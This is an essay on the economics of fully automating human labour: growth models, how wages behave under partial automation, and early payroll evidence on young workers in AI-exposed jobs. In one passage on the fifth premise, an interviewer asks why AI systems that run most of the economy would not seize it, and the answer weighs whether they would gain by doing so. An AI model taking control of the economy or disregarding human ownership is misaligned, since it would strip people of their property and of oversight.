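# Is faster automation of labour good? Wages, capital ownership and property rights under AI

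## The argument for faster automation and the terms it uses

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Earlier waves took over particular tasks, such as weaving, reaping and arithmetic, and left the rest to people. Some AI developers now aim to build software and robots that could do any job. Many people who hear of this want the change to come slowly, if at all. A smaller group of economists and developers thinks people will be better off the sooner machines take over human work.

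Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a podcast interview of April 2025, put the question to two members of that group, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded a company with the aim of automating all work. A little over two hours in, at about 2:12:00, he remarked that many people think it a bad idea to hurry this along, and asked why they thought it good. Erdil's reply took about a minute. With the parts that he and Besiroglu supplied elsewhere in the conversation, it comes to six premises:

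1. Automating labour greatly raises economic growth. Erdil expects a gain in wealth and in the variety of products that is probably larger than the whole difference between 1800 and today.
2. Wages rise at first. AI systems take over part of a person's work, or work that goes alongside it, and employers pay more for what the person still does.
3. Wages later fall, but people by then own enough capital to live on. The fall comes from what Erdil calls arbitrage: no employer goes on paying a person more than an AI system costs for the same work.
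4. Governments and others support the people who own no capital.
5. Governments and AI systems still honour human ownership when AI systems do nearly all the work.
6. Arriving sooner gains more than it risks.

Erdil said of the fourth premise only that there would be ways for people without capital to end up much better off than today. Six months later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expanded on it in *Life after work*. They expect welfare programmes to grow as countries grow richer, and the risk of destitution looks small to them "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". They also allow that wages may end up too low to keep a person alive.

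The fifth premise comes from earlier in the interview, when Patel asked why AI systems that ran most of the economy would not simply take it over, as the East India Company took over much of India. Erdil answered that AI systems would grow up inside existing norms and rules, that breaking those rules has drawbacks, and that systems already receiving almost all the income would gain little by seizing the rest. *Life after work* describes the AI workforce as something like a staff of servants, with the income going to the humans they serve, whereas in Erdil's answer the AI systems collect most of the income themselves. People end up richer than they are now in both scenarios, but they own very different fractions of the world.

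On the sixth premise, Patel objected that speed hardly matters if haste makes the change less likely to go well. Besiroglu doubted that it does, and valued a single year at tens of trillions of dollars. Erdil also thought it unclear whether speeding up or slowing down makes disaster more likely. When pressed, he claimed only that speed does not harm safety. His case for hurrying is therefore that gaining a year brings a benefit people can count on, while it could raise or lower the risk of disaster.

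The premises depend on one another. Growth supplies the wealth that owners live on in the third premise and that governments distribute in the fourth. The second premise supports the third, because most people buy whatever capital they have out of their wages, and a period of high pay would let them buy more before pay collapsed. Once wages fall, the rest of the argument depends on the fifth premise, because shareholders get no income from a firm that stops paying them, and a government that can no longer collect taxes has nothing to distribute.

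### Who makes the case

Erdil and Besiroglu founded the company, Mechanize, with Matthew Barnett. All three had worked at Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. The move angered some people who had thought of Epoch as neutral. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, quotes the head of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor. In the same article, Besiroglu defends himself with a shorter form of the argument above, saying that people's work becomes more valuable in roles that AI cannot fill, and that if wages do drop, people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare.

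Mechanize builds and sells training environments for AI. Each is a simulated workplace in which a model attempts a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a fault in one, and software grades the result. The developer then uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Mechanize sells to the leading AI laboratories and does not train models itself. It has begun with software engineering. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic, one of those laboratories, had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year.

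The founders therefore earn money from the automation they recommend. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, measured their potential market by total wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. *Life after work* ends with an invitation to apply for a job. Patel disclosed on the interview's page that he is an investor too. The fullest statements of the case thus come from people with a financial stake in it. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and people who sincerely believed it might well start such a company.

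### The terms

*Full automation* means that AI and robots can do every task people are paid to do, at lower cost than people. *Partial automation* means that machines do some tasks and people are still needed for the rest. A hotel where a machine washes the sheets and a cleaner makes the beds is partly automated. Under full automation, a robot could also make the beds at lower cost than the cleaner, and the cleaner could find no other job anywhere that a person would do more cheaply than a machine.

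*Capital* is everything productive besides human labour and natural resources: machines, buildings, computers, robots. In a barber's shop, it includes the chair and the scissors. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, also counts land as capital, but economists who want to know what will stay scarce after automation have reason to treat land separately. A robot is capital under either definition. When one replaces a barber, the money customers pay for haircuts goes to the robot's owner as income instead of to the barber as wages.

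The *labour share* is the fraction of total income that goes to workers as wages, and the *capital share* is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. If a barber's shop has $1,000 left each day after paying for supplies, and the barbers take home $600 while the owner of the shop and its equipment keeps $400, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. Popular Information, a newsletter, reports that the official U.S. labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*, divides workers' pay by the sector's output, and it leaves out farms and government. The remaining 47% or so also covers wear and tear on equipment and some taxes, so it overstates what owners can spend. Trammell estimates that the capital share in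 the developed world has historically been between 20 and 40%.

The *marginal product of labour* is the extra output from one more unit of work. Suppose two baristas serve 40 cups of coffee an hour and a third brings the total to 50. The third barista's marginal product is ten cups an hour. If each cup earns the café $2 after the cost of beans and milk, the owner will pay the third barista up to $20 an hour, and in a competitive market rival cafés bid the wage up to about that level. If all three are equally skilled, they all earn this wage, because the owner would lose the same ten cups an hour by letting any one of them go. The wage depends on this marginal product rather than on average output, which is nearly 17 cups each, so output per worker can rise while wages fall.

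Whether accumulating capital helps workers or owners more depends on how useful extra capital is without extra labour. Trammell's example is hammers and hands: a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. Capital and labour are *gross complements* if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and *gross substitutes* if it raises that share.

Carpenters and hammers are gross complements in the following invented example. Ten carpenters rent ten hammers and together produce $1,000 of work a day, of which $300 goes to the hammers' owners and $700 to the carpenters. The owners then add ten more hammers. The spares are of some use, so output rises to $1,100 a day, but hammers are now so plentiful that the daily rent on each falls from $30 to $5. The owners now collect $100 a day, about 9% of output, down from 30%, and each carpenter's daily pay rises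 from $70 to $100.

Next suppose that the new hammers can do much of the carpentry unattended. Output rises to $1,280, and the rent per hammer falls only to $26. The owners collect $520, or 41% of output, which makes hammers and carpenters gross substitutes. Each carpenter earns $76, still slightly more than before. Wages and the capital share can therefore rise together, so predicting one is not enough to predict the other.

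*Perfect substitutes*, the extreme case, are inputs that can replace one another at a fixed rate, however much of each there is. If one robot could always do the work of two warehouse packers, no firm would pay two packers more than the cost of one robot, and the packers' wage would fall whenever robots became cheaper. Erdil assumes something close to perfect substitution in the remark about arbitrage.

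*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when all the inputs counted in a model double. If a bakery doubles its ovens, bakers, flour and floor space, it has constant returns if it makes twice as many loaves, decreasing returns if it makes fewer than that, and increasing returns if it makes more. Returns can look decreasing when a model leaves out an input. If an economist counts only ovens and bakers, and the kitchen stays the same size, the bakers get in one another's way and output less than doubles. The kitchen floor is then acting as a *fixed factor*, an input that investment cannot increase. Land is a better example, since a bakery can eventually rent a bigger kitchen, but a beach hotel that adds storeys still has the same amount of beach.

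A *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. A labourer earns a subsistence wage if a day's pay covers only that day's food and a bed for the night.

The remaining terms belong to the fourth and fifth premises. *Expropriation* means taking property from its owners without their consent or full compensation. It can happen at once, as when a town takes a family's field for a road and pays half its price, or gradually, as when a government lets a pension it owes fall further behind prices every year. *Title* is the legal claim to an asset, and *control* is the power to decide what is done with it. Someone who owns a flat but lives abroad has title, while the letting agent who holds the keys and picks the tenants has much of the control. People could keep title to nearly everything in an automated economy but control little of it.

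*Economic agency* is the ability to affect what is produced and who receives it, by working, owning, buying or deciding. A bus driver has some because she and her coworkers can strike, some because she can change supermarkets, and a little more if she holds shares or sits on the town council. Full automation would take away the agency she has as a worker, and the argument for it depends on the other kinds making up the loss.

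### Three separate questions

Discussions of Mechanize often treat three questions as one: whether full automation is good, whether reaching it sooner is good, and whether anyone can change the date. The first question compares a world with full automation to a world without it, and most of the six premises concern this comparison. The second compares reaching full automation earlier with reaching it later, which is the subject of the sixth premise. A person can welcome full automation and still want preparations finished before it arrives. The third is a factual question about how much companies, governments and researchers can alter the date.

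In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation is desirable, that people should hasten it, and that it is inevitable because a country that refused it would fall far behind the rest. To support the claim of inevitability, they also cite inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Such examples suggest that a technology will arrive whoever works on it, but not when. The three concede that bans and regulation can cause delay, and as founders of a company that exists to bring automation forward, they must assume that the date can move. But if rivals would have done the same work at the same time, the company has little effect on the date, and its haste does correspondingly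 little good or harm.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, rejects the determinism outright. He holds that developers can advance some technologies ahead of others. On this view, people might also choose the order of inventions, so someone could want tools that assist workers to come before machines that replace them.

How much time is at stake depends on when full automation would come if nobody sped it up. In the interview with Patel, Erdil guessed that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would appear around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat earlier. Someone who expects it within a few years can agree with them about where automation leads but disagree about speeding it up, because a year of delay would then be a much larger share of the time left to prepare.

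## Why automating labour would raise growth

An economy produces more when it has more workers, more capital or better methods. The number of workers grows slowly because a child takes about twenty years to become one, and no company can shorten that by spending more. Capital can grow as fast as people are willing to save, but machines need people to run them, so an extra machine adds little once everyone is busy.

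A standard formula shows how quickly the gain from adding capital alone shrinks. Output is K^0.35 × L^0.65, where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling capital multiplies output by 2^0.35, a gain of about 27%. Doubling it again yields another 27% but takes twice as many additional machines. Wear and tear grows in proportion to the number of machines, while output grows more slowly, so a country that saves a fixed fraction of its output eventually spends all its savings on replacements. From then on, output per person rises only if methods improve. If labour doubled along with capital, output would also double, because 2^0.35 × 2^0.65 = 2.

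Full automation would let firms double both labour and capital. A firm that wanted more workers could buy computers and robots made by other computers and robots. Investing output would enlarge this machine workforce, which would then produce more output to invest.

Economists write this case as output = A × K, where K is capital, now including the machine workforce, and A is the output each unit of capital produces in a year. The growth rate is then the saving rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. Suppose there are 100 units of capital and A is 1, so output is 100. People save 30 and 10 units wear out, so the next year begins with 120. Output grows by 20% every year and doubles in a little under four years.

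This growth does not require new inventions. *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) reaches the same result for an economy with many industries and occupations. The result depends on two main conditions. It must be profitable for robots to replace people in making robots once other machinery is cheap enough, and some households must be patient enough to keep saving. If robot factories still needed people, scarce labour would raise the cost of each new robot, and the same savings would buy fewer of them.

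The growth rate depends heavily on A. If A were 0.4, the same saving and depreciation rates would give ordinary growth of 2% a year. According to the page for Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, the economy would double every year after full automation. That would require an A of about 3.7, meaning that machines would produce nearly four times their own value each year.

### Models of explosive growth

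In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a single year. They wrote the review at Epoch AI, before founding Mechanize.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's models adds research. Every factory can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its machines and also gains ideas can more than double its output. Growth then accelerates. Ideas also get harder to find, which counteracts this acceleration. A figure that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues' study of US productivity implies that each doubling of research effort raises productivity by about a quarter. With returns that low, growth still accelerates if doubling capital and machine labour raises output by more than about 60%.

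In another model, they leave out research and estimate the cost of a machine worker. They assume that an AI system needs as much computation as a human brain, put this at 10^15 operations a second, and price the hardware at about $15,000. At that price, growth passes 30% a year if people save a fifth of output, as Western countries have done.

The result is sensitive to assumptions about cost. Some estimates of the brain's computation are ten times higher, and at 2023 prices the formula would then require people to save everything they produce. The $15,000 also doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each, and adding one per worker would raise the required saving rate to about 83%. But they expect prices to fall. The cost of computation was halving roughly every two and a half years, and robots would probably get cheaper as factories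 made more of them.

In *GATE* (2025), a larger model from Epoch AI, investment in chips and AI research increases the share of tasks AI can do. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in chips. An imaginary planner makes every investment decision to give a typical household the most consumption over time. Building quickly costs extra, and technology outside AI doesn't improve. As machines take over more tasks, the economy moves towards the A × K case. In the post that launched the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent rate of 3% a year.

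Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the GATE model could pass 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. They then tested less favourable assumptions, in which developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors doubted that AI would get beyond 30% of tasks, and workers who lost one task never moved to another. With 40% of tasks automated, growth still reached 12% a year, about the fastest that East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century. It became explosive around full automation.

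However, with its default settings, GATE also projects $25 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2025 and 23% growth in the world economy in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely, and they cannot fully explain why the investment figure is so far from what happened. Epoch AI attributes part of the problem to the model's assumption that software can replace any worker without a robot. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, pointed out that it holds fixed how much human and AI work depend on each other and leaves out new tasks. GATE is therefore better evidence that the feedback could be strong than of when it would start.

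### Tasks that hold back the rest

Many economists accept the mechanism but expect it to take a long time to raise growth, because people will go on doing some tasks that everything else depends on. Suppose that building a house takes ten tasks, with one worker on each, and the crew finishes a house a day. Machines take over nine of the tasks and do them almost instantly. The crew still finishes one house a day, because the tenth worker, who inspects the wiring, can inspect only one house a day. If the other nine retrain as inspectors, the crew finishes ten houses a day. Output then stays at ten a day until machines can inspect wiring too, however good they become at the other nine tasks.

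A computer can invert a matrix at once, but someone must still decide which matrix to invert. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks like this weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. A blog summary of his argument is titled *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026).

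Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the gain from automation therefore comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

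When Jones and Tonetti project their model forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. No real economy could have infinite income, but the date marks when growth explodes in the model. In an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, bottlenecks could also hold growth down, but growth could explode if AI took over all production of both goods and ideas.

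The numbers are tentative. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic", and they mark the draft as preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the more basic objection that new ideas in the model improve all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the most money is. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could enlarge. Coey acknowledges that he has not built a model that includes the changes he suggests.

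In Erdil and Besiroglu's own partial-automation model, bottlenecks limit output much less. If people keep 10% of tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited quantity, output rises a hundredfold. Moving all the workers onto the remaining tasks raises output tenfold, as in the house example. Output rises another tenfold because plenty of the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of the rest, a substitution the builders' crew could not make. If people keep a quarter of tasks and substitution is much weaker, output rises eightfold, and growth would exceed 30% a year only if that rise took less than eight years.

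Tasks depend on one another in both models, so they differ mainly in how fast automation happens. Erdil and Besiroglu assume machines can do unlimited work on every automated task, though they acknowledge that all the computers of 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate tasks one by one over decades, as machines become cheap enough. We should expect a boom if AI automates the last tenth of tasks soon after the rest, but not if that tenth takes fifty years.

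The lowest forecasts cover a shorter period. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who make different data choices and estimate 0.7. Both estimates are for an economy where people still do most tasks, so neither contradicts a forecast about full automation.

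### Resources, rules and slow adoption

Machines also need land and energy, which could limit output even if labour did not. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the planet carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Output could therefore grow nearly a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. That limit is generous because it assumes people would build over every farm and forest, and an economy growing at 30% a year would reach it in under eighteen years. Land and energy would allow explosive growth for a while, but it would then stop unless people learned to produce more from the same land.

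Governments might also block automation by restricting the training of large models, keeping copyrighted data from developers, or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because they would have to hold nearly everywhere for decades despite a huge incentive to break them. Their precedent is England, which from the 1780s tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, but a country can more easily restrict its use in its own hospitals. A rule that a doctor must sign every prescription would also keep human labour as a bottleneck, even where a machine could do the work.

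Unreliable AI could have the same effect, because firms would keep people on to check its work. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could prevent explosive growth if people still had to do a quarter of tasks and the other tasks were poor substitutes for those.

Adoption could take a long time. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would average about 12% a year, far above today's growth but below the explosive threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu expect at most 30 to 40 years between AI's first large economic effects and full automation, based on how quickly developers can increase computing power. Such estimates are more informative about when AI could do a job than about when a builder or a school would start using it. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE doesn't model this delay either.

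The economist Tyler Cowen objects that intelligence is often not the scarce resource. A drug company with brilliant researchers still has to wait months to see whether patients recover, and an electricity company with perfect designs still needs planning permission. Besiroglu accepts part of this. In the interview with Patel, he compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change as well. He expects AI to bring a similarly broad transformation. Robots that dig and build would ease shortages of manual labour, but they would do much less to shorten patients' recovery times or resolve neighbours' objections.

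After weighing these and other objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do nearly all the work. They consider odds below 20% unreasonably low.

### What the statistics show so far

US output per hour, excluding farming and government, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

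It is unclear how much AI contributed to that improvement. The faster period began before chatbots were widely used, and it includes the pandemic, which closed some businesses and moved many workers to others. Productivity growth also has not risen as AI has improved. It fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish newspaper report. Single quarters are a poor guide. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reported a first estimate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, more than twice the revised rate for the full year.

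Official figures could miss some of the benefit because many digital services are free, but they are unlikely to have missed a boom. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014.

Under both Jones and Tonetti's model and Erdil and Besiroglu's, we would also expect ordinary growth in 2026, while people still do most of the work. This year's growth therefore can't settle what would happen under full automation, though it makes GATE's 23% for 2027 look even less likely. Output per hour will also become a worse measure as automation spreads, since a factory with no staff has no hours to divide by. A large machine workforce would show up more clearly in total output, which would rise much faster than 2 or 3% a year while people worked no more than before. Parkiet reports that American hours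 rose by 0.2% and output by 2.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

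## Wages while machines do only some of the work

Erdil's second premise is that wages rise while AI does part of the work and people do the rest. Economists usually examine this with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, which treats production as a long list of tasks. People can do every task, and machines can do some. When machines become able to do another task, they displace the people who were doing it, who then have to compete for other work. But production also gets cheaper, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. Wages rise if this productivity gain outweighs the displacement.

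### A worker with two tasks

A bag-maker spends an hour cutting the leather for each bag and an hour stitching it, so she makes four bags in an eight-hour day. If each bag brings in $30 after the cost of the leather, her day's work is worth $120, and competition between workshops pushes her pay close to that.

A machine then takes over the cutting at almost no cost. She stitches for all eight hours and finishes eight bags, worth $240. A workshop that kept paying her $120 would lose her to a rival that offered more, so her pay can double.

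This works because she did both tasks. Suppose instead that Ana only cuts and Ben only stitches. Together they make eight bags a day and earn $120 each. Once the machine does the cutting, the workshop still makes eight bags a day, because Ben can't stitch any faster. His pay could rise towards $240, but nobody will pay Ana more for cutting than it costs to run the machine. If she learns to stitch, they can make 16 bags and earn $240 each. Trammell points out that when people can't move between kinds of work, the same technology can raise some people's wages and lower others'.

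The doubling also depends on customers buying twice as many bags at the old price. If every workshop doubles its output and the price drops to $20, the bag-maker earns $160. At $15 she is back to $120, and at $10 she earns $80 and would do better in another trade. Her pay rises only if the price falls by less than half. If customers want no more bags at any price, half the bag-makers have to find other work.

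Limited demand is less of a problem for the economy as a whole, because people who spend less on bags can spend more on something else. In a later interview with Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, cited the economist David Ricardo, who came to fear around 1820 that machines would leave workers without jobs. Machines did take over most of the jobs Ricardo knew, but the goods they made became cheap and people spent the savings on services. Imas said that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is now higher than at any time except the peak in 2000.

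Workers who move to other jobs may still end up worse off. Between 1920 and 1940, automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators. Imas cited research showing that most of them found other work, but at lower pay and often for fewer hours than they wanted.

Finally, the machine has to save a lot of money. If it costs $115 a day to run, the original bag-maker's eight bags leave only $125 for her pay. If it costs $119 and replaces Ana, the workshop saves $1 a day and Ana loses $120. Ben's pay hardly changes, and there is almost no new wealth to compensate her with. Trammell thinks an economy is unlikely to be in this position for long, because technology that could replace so many workers would probably also make output grow fast. He makes an exception for machines that are only "a hair" more productive than the people they replace.

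### How long the rise can last

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, from adding up a spreadsheet, which takes very little, to walking over rough ground, which takes a lot. In their model, computing power grows at a steady rate, so machines can do harder tasks every year. The tasks depend on one another, as cutting and stitching do in making clothes, but doing more of one can partly make up for doing less of another.

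In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has enough machinery to do the work of ten people for every person in it. Automation raises wages at first, because using the plentiful machinery for another task frees people for the work that limits production. By their formula, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines do about 82% of tasks. After that, people crowd into so few tasks that an extra worker adds little. The wage falls by about 85% from its peak by the time machines can do 91% of tasks, even though people still do the other 9%. People are then no scarcer than machines, and a person earns only what a machine earns for the same work.

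That example holds the amount of machinery fixed. But automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and investment.

If the supply of difficult tasks never runs out, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow by about 2% a year in the long run if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation increases wage growth until machines are taking over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that rate, investment starts to fall behind automation, and above 18% a year wages collapse. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save, though Trammell disputes how low they would go.

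Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Case | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by roughly 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Run out in year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Run out in year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

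The second premise holds only if wages first rise enough for people to save, then fall as Erdil expects. In the business-as-usual case, wages rise but don't fall. In the 20-year case, they rise only slightly before falling. This case is the closest of the four to Erdil's own forecast that AI will be able to do all remote work by about 2045. Physical work might take longer to automate, which would give wages more time to grow.

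Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI also speeds up research, wages can rise along with income from capital.

The model has only one kind of worker, who can switch immediately to any remaining task, so Ana's problem can't arise. That makes it better evidence about average pay than about a typical worker's pay. It also leaves out new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo consider an important source of demand for labour. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old skills. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to define a goal, write, read the result and judge it, all of which people did before the job existed. If Korinek and Suh are right, a new job protects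 workers only while it includes something machines can't do.

### Average pay so far

The official U.S. labour share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, enough to keep average hourly pay flat through a 21% rise in output per hour. But official growth rates imply that output per hour has risen by about 38% since 2007 alone, so average hourly pay, measured in the prices of what businesses sell, has gone up, though by less than output. The average includes executives and highly paid engineers, so it can rise without the median worker gaining anything.

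Even the fall in the labour share is in dispute. Imas told Patel that accounting rules have changed considerably over the past 30 or 40 years, and he cited a paper by Atkinson in which the share does not fall if the accounting stays the same. Most of that period also came before companies used generative AI, so the trend is weak evidence of its effects.

It is also weak evidence about the later part of Korinek and Suh's curve. In the same interview, Trammell argued that nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still help to make the machines that make each product. Across the whole supply chain, capital receives only about half the income from American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable. Past automation is good evidence that wages can rise while people remain necessary, but we can't infer from it how much longer they will be necessary.

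### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were already changing wages, the effect should appear first in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

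They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other three fifths, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

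Employers mostly achieved this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising, and the gains were clearest for workers over 40. One possible reason is that a language model can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, while it makes practical experience more useful. In the bag workshop, the machine does the cutting that a newcomer would have been hired to do, and the experienced worker still does the stitching.

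Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries, after inflation, grew at about the same rate in occupations exposed to AI as in others. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, and employers are often slow to change salaries. Automation also tends to raise pay when it takes over the routine part of a job and leaves the expert part, and to lower pay when it takes over the expert part.

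Tucker (2026), in the U.S. Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, also found fewer early-career hires in exposed industries, using government records. Early-career earnings grew slightly more slowly in those industries than in others. Freelancers' pay can adjust sooner because they negotiate each job separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which the monthly earnings of writers on one online platform were 5.2% lower four months after ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study in which demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

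### Other explanations

Young graduates have had a harder time finding work, but AI may not be the main reason. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7% in June, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to New York Fed figures in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that graduates were losing ground to other workers years before generative AI spread. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years for young people without degrees, although far fewer of them work in occupations exposed to AI.

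Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether AI had hurt this year's graduates. They used the monthly government household survey and compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers, since graduate unemployment always jumps in June. The unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek news report on the study. That was higher than last summer but within the normal range, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but they also found no significant increase in this broader rate in 2026.

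This can be reconciled with the payroll study. Someone who can't get a junior programming job may take a job in a shop or a clinic, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. In the ADP firms, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses among young people, so their total employment fell by only about 2%. The household survey could also miss a modest effect because its sample is small. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same survey, they found too few people of each age in each occupation to get clear results.

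Remote work is the strongest rival explanation. New workers learn partly by sitting near experienced ones, so employers with empty offices may prefer people who already know the job. Many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can do, which makes the two causes hard to separate. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher graduate unemployment in 2026 in occupations where remote work is common. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. The link weakened much less in the payroll data, where young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth before accounting for remote work, and 15 points less after.

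Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) also reject AI as the explanation. They raise interest rates as one alternative, since rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. The gap has also kept growing even though rates have since come down.

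Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Comparing occupations with similar proportions of graduates halves the gap, to about 9 points. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

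The size of the gap is also uncertain because the data sources differ. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in a large government survey, whose margin of error included zero. The estimates were close for professional, information and financial services, at more than 20 points in both sources, and differed mainly for education, health and public administration. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. About 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 just reversed that boom, but the rest took them well below their pre-boom level.

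A study of more than 21,000 American firms found that entry-level employment grew by 12% over two years at those that spent the most on AI. The finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs did the study, which NPR reported. The finding counts against the idea that firms that buy AI generally stop hiring beginners. It doesn't show that AI creates junior jobs, because growing firms may simply have more money for both recruits and software.

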